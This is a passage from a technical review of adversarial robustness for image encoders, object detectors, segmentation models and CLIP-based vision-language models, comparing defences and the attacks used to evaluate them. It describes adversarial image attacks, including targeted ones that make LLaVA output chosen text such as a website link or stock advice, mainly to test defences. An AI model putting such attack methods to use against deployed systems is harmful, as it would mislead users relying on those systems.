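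More recent work uses DINOv2, a family of large self-supervised transformers that serve as the backbone of many vision systems. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that these models are extremely vulnerable to attacks that disrupt their features without targeting a particular task. As a defence, it adds a few trainable tokens to the transformer's input and trains them on only 1,600 ImageNet images, for eight versions of DINOv2. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) instead fine-tunes the encoders of DINO and DINOv2 with FARE, which pulls the features of attacked images towards the original encoder's features for the clean images, with an attack budget of 4/255. The fine-tuned encoders also agreed better with people's judgements of which images look alike, so the alignment did more than preserve the original features.

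FARE uses the original encoder as a fixed target, a choice that ProFeAT's ablation gave evidence against. Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, defend the same choice for class probabilities. They start with an ordinary classifier already in use and only a small set of unlabelled images from its new surroundings. Their method, TgRA, uses RSLAD's loss with different weights on the two terms and a clean teacher. TRADES instead compares the student's prediction on the attacked image with its own prediction on the clean one. Bianchettin and colleagues show that training then shifts the target too, which a fixed teacher prevents. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with altered lighting and colour, they report steadier training, less sensitivity to the weight on the attacked images and a better trade-off between clean and robust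 accuracy.

The two results may be compatible. A stable target helps during a short adaptation on a few images because the student has little time to recover if its own predictions drift. Addepalli and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on a full dataset, which gives the student time to find features that are easier to defend than the teacher's. TgRA also matches only class probabilities, so the internal features can change freely.

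## Evidence from object detection and segmentation

Many practical vision systems have to locate objects as well as identify them. Object detectors draw a box around each object, and segmentation models label every pixel. Xu and colleagues tested feature alignment on detectors in 2020, using an ordinary detector's features from clean images as a fixed target. They reported clear gains but used a weak attack, and stronger attacks have since broken other defences for detection and segmentation.

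### What the models output and how attackers fool them

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled box closely enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset horizontally by 3 pixels, they share 70 pixels and cover 130, so their IoU is 0.54. With an offset of 4 pixels, it is 0.43, which is below the common threshold of 0.5.

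Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector finds every object without false alarms. For each class, the evaluator sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and, at each correct box, computes the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. AP is roughly the average of these precisions over all labelled objects, with missed objects counting as zero. Suppose the test images contain two cats, and the detector's three cat boxes are right, wrong and right, in order of confidence. The precision is 1 at the first cat and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 83 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the detector misses the second cat, AP is 50. The final score is the average over classes. The AP figures below use an IoU threshold of 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

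A detector's training loss has a classification part and a localisation part, and PGD can raise either or both. The attack may remove correct boxes, create false ones or change the predicted classes.

A segmentation model gives every pixel a class. Its usual score is the mean IoU (mIoU), which averages the following ratio over the classes $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

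$TP_c$ counts the pixels the model correctly labels $c$, $FP_c$ the pixels it wrongly labels $c$, and $FN_c$ the pixels of class $c$ that it misses. If a cat covers 100 pixels and the model finds 80 of them but also labels 20 background pixels as cat, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. An attacker has to change the labels of more than 100,000 pixels with a single perturbation, which is harder than changing one label.

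### Aligning a detector to clean features

Xu and colleagues added two alignment terms to adversarial training. Knowledge-Distilled Feature Alignment (KDFA) pulls the detector's features on the attacked image towards a teacher's features on the clean image. Self-Supervised Feature Alignment (SSFA) pulls them towards the detector's own features on the clean image. With $x'$ as the attacked image and $h_S$ and $h_T$ as the student's and teacher's features, the loss is

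$$\tfrac12 L(x') + \tfrac12 L(x) + \beta\big[1-\cos\big(h_S(x'),h_T(x)\big)\big] + \gamma\big[1-\cos\big(h_S(x'),h_S(x)\big)\big]$$

$L$ is the ordinary detection loss. The features come from the last layer of the backbone and are averaged over positions, and SSFA applies a stop-gradient to the clean features. The weights β and γ are both 10 for YOLO-V3, a one-stage detector, and both 1 for Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them.

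The teacher is a non-robust detector trained only on clean images, and the student starts from its weights. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, an ordinary YOLO-V3 scored 54.5 on clean images and 6.5 under attack. The teacher processes only clean images, so any robustness must come from the student's own adversarial training.

Xu and colleagues generated the training attacks with one, two or three PGD steps of size 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They tested with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, and averaged the AP under attacks of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. The next table shows the results on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. Each cell gives AP on clean images, followed by average AP under attack. MTD, by Zhang and Wang, is an earlier defence that builds its training attacks from the classification and localisation losses separately.

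| Method | Faster R-CNN, 1 step | Faster R-CNN, 2 steps | Faster R-CNN, 3 steps | YOLO-V3, 1 step | YOLO-V3, 2 steps | YOLO-V3, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4 / 7.4 | 82.4 / 23.6 | 82.2 / 13.7 | 72.4 / 20.1 | 66.5 / 21.7 | 60.4 / 20.1 |
| MTD | 83.3 / 10.6 | 82.8 / 24.7 | 82.1 / 17.3 | 70.2 / 20.8 | 65.9 / 22.8 | 58.1 / 20.6 |
| KDFA | 83.3 / 13.3 | 82.8 / 27.3 | 82.3 / 21.7 | 73.9 / 21.7 | 70.2 / 24.0 | 67.2 / 24.0 |
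| SSFA | 83.3 / 12.3 | 82.9 / 26.7 | 82.4 / 19.0 | 73.0 / 18.9 | 69.3 / 22.1 | 65.3 / 22.3 |
| KDFA and SSFA | 83.4 / 16.6 | 83.2 / 28.6 | 82.5 / 26.0 | 74.5 / 21.7 | 71.2 / 24.1 | 67.7 / 24.1 |

The two terms together help most for Faster R-CNN with 3-step training, where they raise AP under attack from 13.7 to 26.0 and leave clean AP near 82. But that baseline is unusually weak, since plain adversarial training reached 23.6 with two steps, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why a third step lowered it. If each method uses its best number of steps, alignment raises AP under attack from 23.6 to 28.6, a gain of five points instead of twelve.

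On YOLO-V3, alignment mainly improves clean AP. With 3-step training, it raised clean AP by 7.3 points and AP under attack by 4.0. SSFA did not always help. Used alone with 1-step training, it lowered AP under attack from 20.1 to 18.9. Adding SSFA to KDFA raised clean AP slightly but changed AP under attack by at most 0.1 points.

KDFA alone gave higher AP under attack than SSFA alone in all six comparisons on PASCAL VOC. The same was true on COCO, where Xu and colleagues trained YOLO-V3 with one-step attacks.

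| YOLO-V3 on COCO | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.5 | 6.5 |
| Adversarial training | 49.0 | 8.9 |
| MTD | 48.8 | 8.8 |
| KDFA | 50.6 | 11.0 |
| SSFA | 49.9 | 10.3 |
| KDFA and SSFA | 51.0 | 12.0 |

These results differ from those of Addepalli and colleagues, whose classifiers became less robust when trained to bring their features on attacked inputs closer to a clean teacher's. This may be because Xu and colleagues' student begins as a copy of its teacher and can already produce the teacher's features, while Addepalli and colleagues' student had to learn them during adversarial training. The test attack may also explain the difference.

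### How strong the test attack was

The attack divides the budget by the number of steps, so a 10-step attack changes each pixel value by 0.003 per step. A value can reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. If two of the ten steps go the other way, the total change is 0.018, or 60% of the budget. A standard PGD attack takes larger steps, so it can reach the edge early and use the remaining steps to correct mistakes.

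Averaging over attacks of different lengths also makes the detectors look more robust, because the one-step attack makes up a quarter of the score. A detector that scored 60 against the one-step attack and 10 against each longer attack would average 22.5. This matters especially for detectors trained on one-step attacks, which may learn to resist only those. Xu and colleagues chose a smaller training perturbation partly because they suspected such overfitting when they trained with one large step.

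*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) showed how much an attack's step size can matter. Li, Chen and Hu retested three other detection defences on PASCAL VOC with 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the 8/255 budget. They tried four step sizes, from a tenth of the budget to the full budget, and a quarter did the most damage.

One of the defences, AARD, had a claimed AP of 41.5 under an attack on the classification loss. Li and colleagues tested the released code and trained model with the same budget, but reduced the step size from the full budget to a quarter of it. AP fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an ordinary detector. AARD contains a small network meant to recognise attacked images so that the detector can process them differently. This network recognised images changed in large steps but missed those changed in several small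 steps.

The other two defences, MTD and CWAT, kept some robustness but did no better than plain adversarial training:

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | not tested | not tested |

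SSD is an early one-stage detector. The attack here maximises the classification loss. Attacks on the localisation loss did much less damage, leaving the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with an AP of 40.3.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, MTD beat plain adversarial training by up to 3.6 points under attack, but Li and colleagues found it was 0.8 points worse on Faster R-CNN. The studies trained their detectors differently, so the attack may not be the only cause of the different results. Still, a lead of a few points in the earlier tests is weak evidence of real robustness.

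No one appears to have independently retested KDFA or SSFA, and Li and colleagues did not include them. The two methods are less likely to fail as completely as AARD did, because neither has a component that tries to recognise an attack and the 10-step test already used small steps. But their AP under a standard attack is unknown, and so is how much of the five-point gain would remain.

### Keeping position in the features

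Xu, Chu and colleagues (2021) revised the method a year later in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation*. They argue that KDFA and SSFA can conflict because they pull the attacked features towards two different targets. One target, the teacher's clean features, stays fixed, while the other, the student's clean features, changes during training. For example, if the fixed target is 2 and the other has moved to 4, equally weighted squared-error versions of the two terms pull the attacked feature towards 3, which matches neither target.

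UDFA adds a third term that pulls the student's clean features towards the teacher's. In the example, this term pulls the 4 back towards 2, so the targets move closer together. The paper overstates the mathematical justification for this term. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the attacked features to the teacher's is at most the distance from the attacked features to the student's clean ones plus the distance from the clean ones to the teacher's. The paper says that the two sides are equal when distance means the sum of absolute differences, but that holds only if each of the student's clean features lies between the corresponding attacked and teacher features. With a teacher feature of 0, a clean student feature of 2 and an attacked one of 1, the direct distance is 1 but the other two add up to 3.

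UDFA also stops averaging over positions. It compares feature maps position by position at several resolutions, using a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the labelled objects and 0 elsewhere:

$$\frac{\gamma_{\mathrm{fg}}}{N_{\mathrm{fg}}}\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,(S_{hw}-T_{hw})^2 + \frac{\gamma_{\mathrm{bg}}}{N_{\mathrm{bg}}}\sum_{h,w}(1-M_{hw})\,(S_{hw}-T_{hw})^2$$

$S$ and $T$ are the two feature maps, $N_{\mathrm{fg}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{bg}}$ count the foreground and background elements, and the γ weights set the balance between foreground and background. Dividing by separate counts prevents a large background from outweighing a small object. If an object covers 5% of the map and the γ weights are equal, its features together count as much as those in the other 95%.

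The UDFA paper reports AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On PASCAL VOC, UDFA raised the clean AP of a recent detector, GFLV2, by 2.2 points over its teacher, which had only ordinary training. It beat the best earlier adversarial training methods by 1.6 points on clean images and 0.5 points under attack, so the main benefit was again on clean images. The half-point gain has the same weakness as the earlier results, because the attack still used $k$ steps of size $ε/k$ and training used only one step.

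One version of UDFA needs particular care in testing. During training, attacked images pass through separate batch normalization layers, but the finished detector uses only the layers for clean images. Attacks on the finished detector therefore target a combination of weights and normalization that never processed attacked images in training.

### Starting from a robust backbone

A more direct way to make a detector robust is to use a robust backbone. Detectors usually start from a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and earlier defences used backbones trained in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues instead started from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector adversarially on PASCAL VOC, setting the backbone's learning rate ten times lower than that of the other parts so that the backbone would keep most of what it had learned.

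On Faster R-CNN, this raised AP under the classification attack from 19.0 to 32.2 and clean AP from 58.5 to 69.7. Their ablation separates the effect of the backbone from those of the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and the learning rate.

| Starting weights | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
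| Ordinary detector | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust backbone | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust backbone | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust backbone | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust backbone | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The two SGD rows with a full learning rate show that the backbone alone accounts for ten of the thirteen points. But training with AdamW at the full learning rate removed most of this advantage, leaving the robust backbone only about one point better than an ordinary one. Freezing the robust backbone preserved most of the gain, which suggests that much of the detector's robustness comes directly from the features learned on ImageNet.

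Li and colleagues trained detectors with ordinary backbones for up to ten times as long, but the detectors' robustness levelled off well below that of the detector with the robust backbone. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes about three or four times as much computation as ordinary training, but people building detectors can usually use a public model instead. Adversarial training of the detector itself reuses gradients and takes about as long as ordinary training. A version using 10-step PGD took about ten times as long and scored almost the same, 32.4.

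The advantage held for three very different detectors on COCO, under perturbations of up to 4/255. The robust backbone raised AP under the classification attack from 18.6 to 25.5 for Faster R-CNN, from 17.7 to 25.2 for the one-stage detector FCOS, and from 18.4 to 27.7 for DN-DETR, which uses a transformer to predict the boxes. Replacing the ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a more modern backbone of similar size that is more robust on ImageNet, raised AP to about 32 for all three. The choice of backbone affected AP under attack much more than the choice of detector.

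Using a transformer does not by itself make a detector robust. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* that ordinary versions of DETR, the first transformer-based detector, were about as vulnerable to standard attacks as convolutional detectors.

Robust initialisation and feature alignment can be combined. Xu and colleagues' student starts with a backbone that has no robustness and then learns to keep its features stable. A robust backbone already has fairly stable features, and an alignment loss could help preserve them while the detector trains. The loss could also be redundant, because a low learning rate already does much to preserve them. No published experiment seems to compare or combine the two methods under a strong attack.

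### Attacks built for segmentation

Segmentation models went through a similar correction. Cross-entropy works well for attacking a classifier but poorly for attacking many pixels together. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) traces the problem to the gradient. If the model gives the correct class a probability $p$, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's score is $p-1$. This is −0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with $p=0.9$, but −0.99 for a misclassified pixel with $p=0.01$. The gradient therefore directs the attack mostly at pixels that are already misclassified.

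Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) uses three other losses:

- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between the prediction and the true label, and its gradient fades to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong.
- Masked cross-entropy drops every pixel that is already wrong.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. It targets mIoU.

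Each attack runs for 300 steps. The search tended to get stuck when it began with the permitted budget, so each attack starts with twice that budget, drops to 1.5 times, and finishes within the permitted budget. SEA then keeps the most damaging result. It has no gradient-free attack, so it could still overestimate the robustness of a model with masked gradients.

The SEA attack removed almost all measured robustness from DDC-AT, the best-known early defence for segmentation. DDC-AT trains on batches that are half clean and half attacked, and sends them through extra branches of the network. On PASCAL VOC, SEA left 0.2% of pixels correct at a budget of 2/255 and none at 8/255. The older CosPGD attack left 7.1% correct at 2/255.

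In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) had reached the same conclusion by attacking internal features. One of their attacks changes the image so that the backbone's features point towards a random vector, and another combines this with an attack on the output. They concluded that DDC-AT only obscures its gradients. The same attacks would be well suited to testing KDFA and SSFA, because they use cosine similarity and target the backbone's output, as the alignment losses do.

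Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, widened the test to ten attacks and 22 models with adversarial training. Every model trained on batches of half clean and half attacked images scored about zero under attack on every measure. Training the same networks only on attacked images gave some robustness. A PSPNet, a common segmentation network, trained this way labelled 39% of pixels correctly under attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell from about 91% to 79%.

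This result casts some doubt on KDFA and SSFA as well, because Xu and colleagues also gave clean images half the weight in the detection loss, and their detectors kept almost all of their clean AP, as DDC-AT and AARD did. The parallel is imperfect because plain adversarial training with the same half-clean loss is the baseline that alignment improved on, and because the small training perturbation would also help to preserve clean AP. But a defence that barely reduces performance on clean images needs a stronger test than this one received.

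### Robust backbones for segmentation

Croce and colleagues also built a replacement. Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Adversarial Training (PIR-AT) starts from a robust ImageNet backbone, adds a randomly initialised segmentation part, and trains everything on attacked images with a budget of 4/255. On PASCAL VOC, SEA gave these mIoU scores:

| Network and training | Starting backbone | PGD steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
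|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | Ordinary | 3 | 50 | 75.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PSPNet, PIR-AT | Robust | 5 | 50 | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 |
| UPerNet, adversarial | Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| UPerNet, PIR-AT | Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| UPerNet, adversarial | Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| UPerNet, adversarial | Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
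| UPerNet, PIR-AT | Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| UPerNet, adversarial | Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

The large gap between DDC-AT and PIR-AT may not come from the backbone alone, because the two also differ in the number of attack steps and the share of clean images. The UPerNet results are better evidence about the backbone. With two attack steps and 50 epochs, training from an ordinary backbone produced no robustness, while training from a robust one produced an mIoU of 60.8 at 4/255. With five steps, the robust backbone added about six points at either budget.

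Training six times as long from an ordinary backbone almost closed that gap, so on PASCAL VOC the robust backbone mostly saves computation. Li and colleagues' detectors, by contrast, never caught up. Results on ADE20K, a harder dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, look more like those for detectors. After 128 epochs, PIR-AT reached an mIoU of 17.2 at 4/255, compared with 12.8 from an ordinary backbone. PIR-AT had already reached 13.7 after 32 epochs.

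A segmentation model trained from an ordinary backbone with two attack steps performed very well on clean images but had no robustness. In the older detection experiments, Xu and colleagues also started from ordinary weights and trained with one to three attack steps. The failure may not carry over from segmentation to detection, but it is another reason not to rely on the original test.

### Small objects

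The usual mIoU can hide failures on small objects. It pools each class's pixels over the whole test set before computing the ratio, so large objects dominate. Suppose one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. A model that labels the first perfectly and misses the second has a bird IoU of 99%. Averaging the two images' IoUs instead gives 50%.

Halmosi and colleagues computed both versions of mIoU for a PIR-AT model with the ConvNeXt-T backbone. Under their ten attacks at 8/255, its mIoU was 32.8% by the usual method and 13.2% when averaged over images. On clean images the two were close, at 72.1% and 74.1%. The attacks completely erased many small objects but not the large ones. Ignoring background pixels, which make up 74% of the validation set, lowered the image-averaged score under attack to 7.3%.

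Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in detectors. Under the classification attack on COCO, their three ResNet-50 detectors with robust backbones scored between 5.3 and 6.4 on small objects and between 22.2 and 26.7 on large ones. These scores are averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Even without an attack, small objects were much harder to detect. A distant pedestrian is a small object to a driving system, so the system's average score can look acceptable even when it misses the most important objects.

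This is also a problem for alignment losses that average features over the whole image, since a small object contributes little to the average. If an object covers 1% of the positions and an attack removes its response, the channel's average may barely change. UDFA's foreground mask partly addresses this, but it weights all foreground positions equally, so large objects still count for more than small ones in the same image.

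### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most current detectors and segmentation models have no defence against adversarial attacks. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) compared 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors under several attacks and image corruptions. Almost all the segmentation models failed completely under 20-step attacks at 8/255. Detectors with higher clean AP tended to perform slightly better under attack, but the relationship was weak. Architectures that do better on clean images are therefore not much more robust.

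The newest detection defence, *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), limits sensitivity through the architecture instead of an alignment loss. It rebuilds SSD so that nearly every layer in the backbone and classification part has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Such a layer cannot increase the Euclidean length of a change to its input, whatever attack produced the change. The part that predicts box positions remains unconstrained, and the detector has no formal guarantee.

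The evaluation on PASCAL VOC used several attacks with an ℓ2 budget, including 40 steps of PGD against the classification loss. With a budget of 3, the AP of an ordinary SSD fell from 78.7 to 1.8, while that of LipSSD, which was trained without adversarial examples, fell from 56.6 to 16.6. A looser version, SLipSSD, had a higher clean AP than LipSSD, 65.1, but fell to 7.4.

Combining the looser version with MTD shows what the constraint adds to adversarial training. The test uses a budget of 5 and two attacks that did not appear in training. DAG tries to change the class of every detected object, and the mislabelling attack tries to change classes while leaving the boxes in place.

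| Detector | Clean | Classification attack | DAG | Mislabelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD without adversarial training | 65.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 13.6 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 20.3 | 53.7 |

The constrained detector was 3.6 points worse against the attack used in training but 5 to 15 points better against the other two. Constraining the layers therefore seems to make robustness less specific to the training attack. It does not replace adversarial training, since SLipSSD alone did much worse than SSD with MTD.

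These ℓ2 budgets allow only small changes when spread evenly over an image. An SSD input of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, so a budget of 3 changes each by about 1.5/255. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, LipSSD kept an AP of 65.3 under the classification attack while an ordinary SSD fell to 22.9, and the two had similar clean AP. But the budget in that test was 1 and the images were 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so an even spread would change each value by only about 0.14/255. An ℓ2 budget can't be converted directly to an ℓ∞ budget, because an attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels. Even so, the KITTI result provides little evidence about robustness to ℓ∞ attacks as large as 8/255.

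## Robust image encoders reused across tasks

Li and colleagues used robust backbones in their detectors, and Croce and colleagues did the same in their segmentation models, but both groups still trained each model adversarially for its own task. Many current systems rule out such training because they share one public image encoder and keep its weights frozen. If alignment could make that encoder robust, every system built on it might be protected without retraining.

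The two encoders in most of this work are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open vision-language models from 2023, feed CLIP's features to a language model, which describes the image or answers questions about it.

### Attacks on the features alone

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, call a shared frozen encoder a single point of failure, because an image that fools it can disrupt every task at once. An attacker doesn't need to know the task. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, used PGD to minimise the cosine similarity between an image's original and attacked features. They first subtracted the average feature vector, because a large component common to all images would hide the differences.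 For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once (10, 0) is subtracted from both.

A vision transformer such as DINOv2 cuts the image into patches and outputs one feature vector per patch, called a patch token, and a class token that summarises the whole image. The table shows how a small DINOv2 performed on PASCAL VOC when the attack targeted one task or only the patch tokens. The attacks changed the colour values by a root-mean-square of about 2.5/255.

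| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| On the classification output | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation output | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| On the patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |

The segmentation attack left 40.6% of the classifications correct, whereas the patch-token attack damaged each task almost as much as an attack designed for that task. The patch-token attack also cut the captioning score of PaliGemma, Google's vision-language model, from 131.4 to 16.4 without using the model's language component.

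These attacks rarely transferred between encoders trained in different ways, so much of the danger comes from reusing the same encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA images they had altered to fool OpenFlamingo. LLaVA's captioning score fell from about 115 to 25.5, although the two systems have different language models.

### How TeCoA distorts CLIP's features

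CLIP can classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Its text encoder ψ turns a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", into a vector, and its image encoder φ turns the image into a vector. CLIP then predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.

TeCoA (Mao et al., 2022) applies ordinary adversarial training to this classifier. It attacks ImageNet images and trains the image encoder to keep their features closest to the text vector of the correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two ways this harms other uses of the encoder.

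TeCoA's loss compares images only with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so features that separate other categories can disappear with little effect on the loss. On a dataset of car models, CLIP's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% after TeCoA training at 4/255.

TeCoA's loss also uses cosine similarity, so training can freely change the length of the feature vectors. This would not affect zero-shot classification, but LLaVA's language model receives the features unnormalized and was trained on them at their original scale.

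### FARE's loss and its theorem

FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, drops the labels and the text encoder. It starts from a copy of CLIP's image encoder and minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\mathrm{org}}$ is the original encoder, with its weights frozen. This one term does two jobs. It pulls the features of the attacked image $z$ towards the original clean features, and because the unaltered image is itself a permitted $z$, it also limits how far the clean features can drift. Squared error also holds the length of the features in place, which TeCoA's loss does not.

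DeACL likewise uses a frozen encoder's clean features as targets, but it trains a new classifier afterwards, so its student can rearrange the features. FARE's student has to keep the original arrangement because the language model that takes the features as input is not retrained. This is a good reason to use a fixed target here, even though Addepalli and colleagues got better results with a target that changed during training.

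Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small changes in the features cause only small changes in CLIP's similarities. For any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\Big(\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\|_2},\tfrac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\Big)\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

The proof scales all the vectors to length 1. The similarity between an image and a text can then change by at most the distance between the image's vectors before and after fine-tuning, and the triangle inequality limits that distance. If the original features have length 10 and fine-tuning moves them by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. The top class therefore stays the same if its similarity was more than 0.2 higher than any other class's.

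The theorem is about clean images, but its proof works for any two image vectors. Replacing $\phi(x)$ with $\phi(z)$ gives the same bound under attack, where the largest possible distance is the square root of the FARE loss. But as with other alignment losses, training measures only the gap that PGD finds, which can be smaller than the true worst case.

The training is cheap. Two passes over ImageNet with a 10-step attack take about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

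### Results in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder in both systems. They tested two captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets, attacking 500 images from each with up to 100 steps of AutoPGD at a time. The table averages CIDEr, a captioning score that can exceed 100, with the percentage accuracy on questions. The superscripts give the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255.

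| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA² | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE² | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

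The protection carries over to tasks not used in the alignment. FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images, where it scores about 10 points higher in LLaVA and 5 points higher in OpenFlamingo. Its lead under attack is smaller, and in OpenFlamingo at 4/255, FARE² scores 1.4 points below TeCoA².

But the protection is partial, and LLaVA with FARE⁴ keeps only 40% of its clean score under attacks of size 4/255. This may be because FARE aligns only the class token, while LLaVA uses the tokens from an earlier layer. However, Schlarmann and colleagues found that aligning every token used more memory and computation without improving the results, so the mismatch may not matter much.

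Forcing the system to produce a particular sentence is much harder than making its answer worse. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, including a link to a website and advice to sell stocks, using 25 images for each text and 10,000 attack steps. With the original CLIP, every attempt succeeded, even at 2/255. At 4/255, 2.0% of attempts succeeded with FARE² and none with FARE⁴, although with only 150 attempts, the true success rate for FARE⁴ could still be as high as about 2%. Attack length also matters, since attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often.

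Robust encoders also make LLaVA somewhat less reliable on images that haven't been attacked. On a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in the image, its score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE⁴ and to 72.2 with TeCoA⁴.

### Images unlike the training set

FARE uses ImageNet images without their labels, and its effect on other kinds of images varies widely. Schlarmann and colleagues tested zero-shot classification on 13 other datasets.

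| Encoder | Average, clean | Average, 4/255 | Car models, clean | Satellite images, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| TeCoA² | 60.0% | 27.0% | 50.1% | 26.1% |
| FARE² | 67.0% | 20.5% | 70.5% | 25.4% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2% | 31.9% | 37.9% | 22.5% |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1% | 32.4% | 63.8% | 18.3% |

FARE preserves much more of CLIP's ability to tell car models apart than TeCoA does, but it does no better than TeCoA on satellite images. FARE⁴'s accuracy there is 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Training on ImageNet evidently does not keep the features close to CLIP's original ones on images so different from ImageNet's.

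FARE⁴'s small lead over TeCoA⁴ in average accuracy under attack at 4/255 depends largely on one of the 13 datasets. That dataset has two classes of tissue image, healthy and cancerous, and FARE⁴ scores about 50% on it with or without an attack, which is what guessing would give. Without that dataset, the averages are 31.0% for FARE⁴ and 30.9% for TeCoA⁴.

Three papers from 2026 try to make the robustness carry over better. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* argues that training on a substitute classification dataset moves the encoder too far from CLIP's original training, and proposes adversarial fine-tuning that resembles that training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* creates its attacks using richer text descriptions and reports a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Like FARE, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*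 fine-tunes CLIP once, then places it in LLaVA for classification, captioning and question answering.

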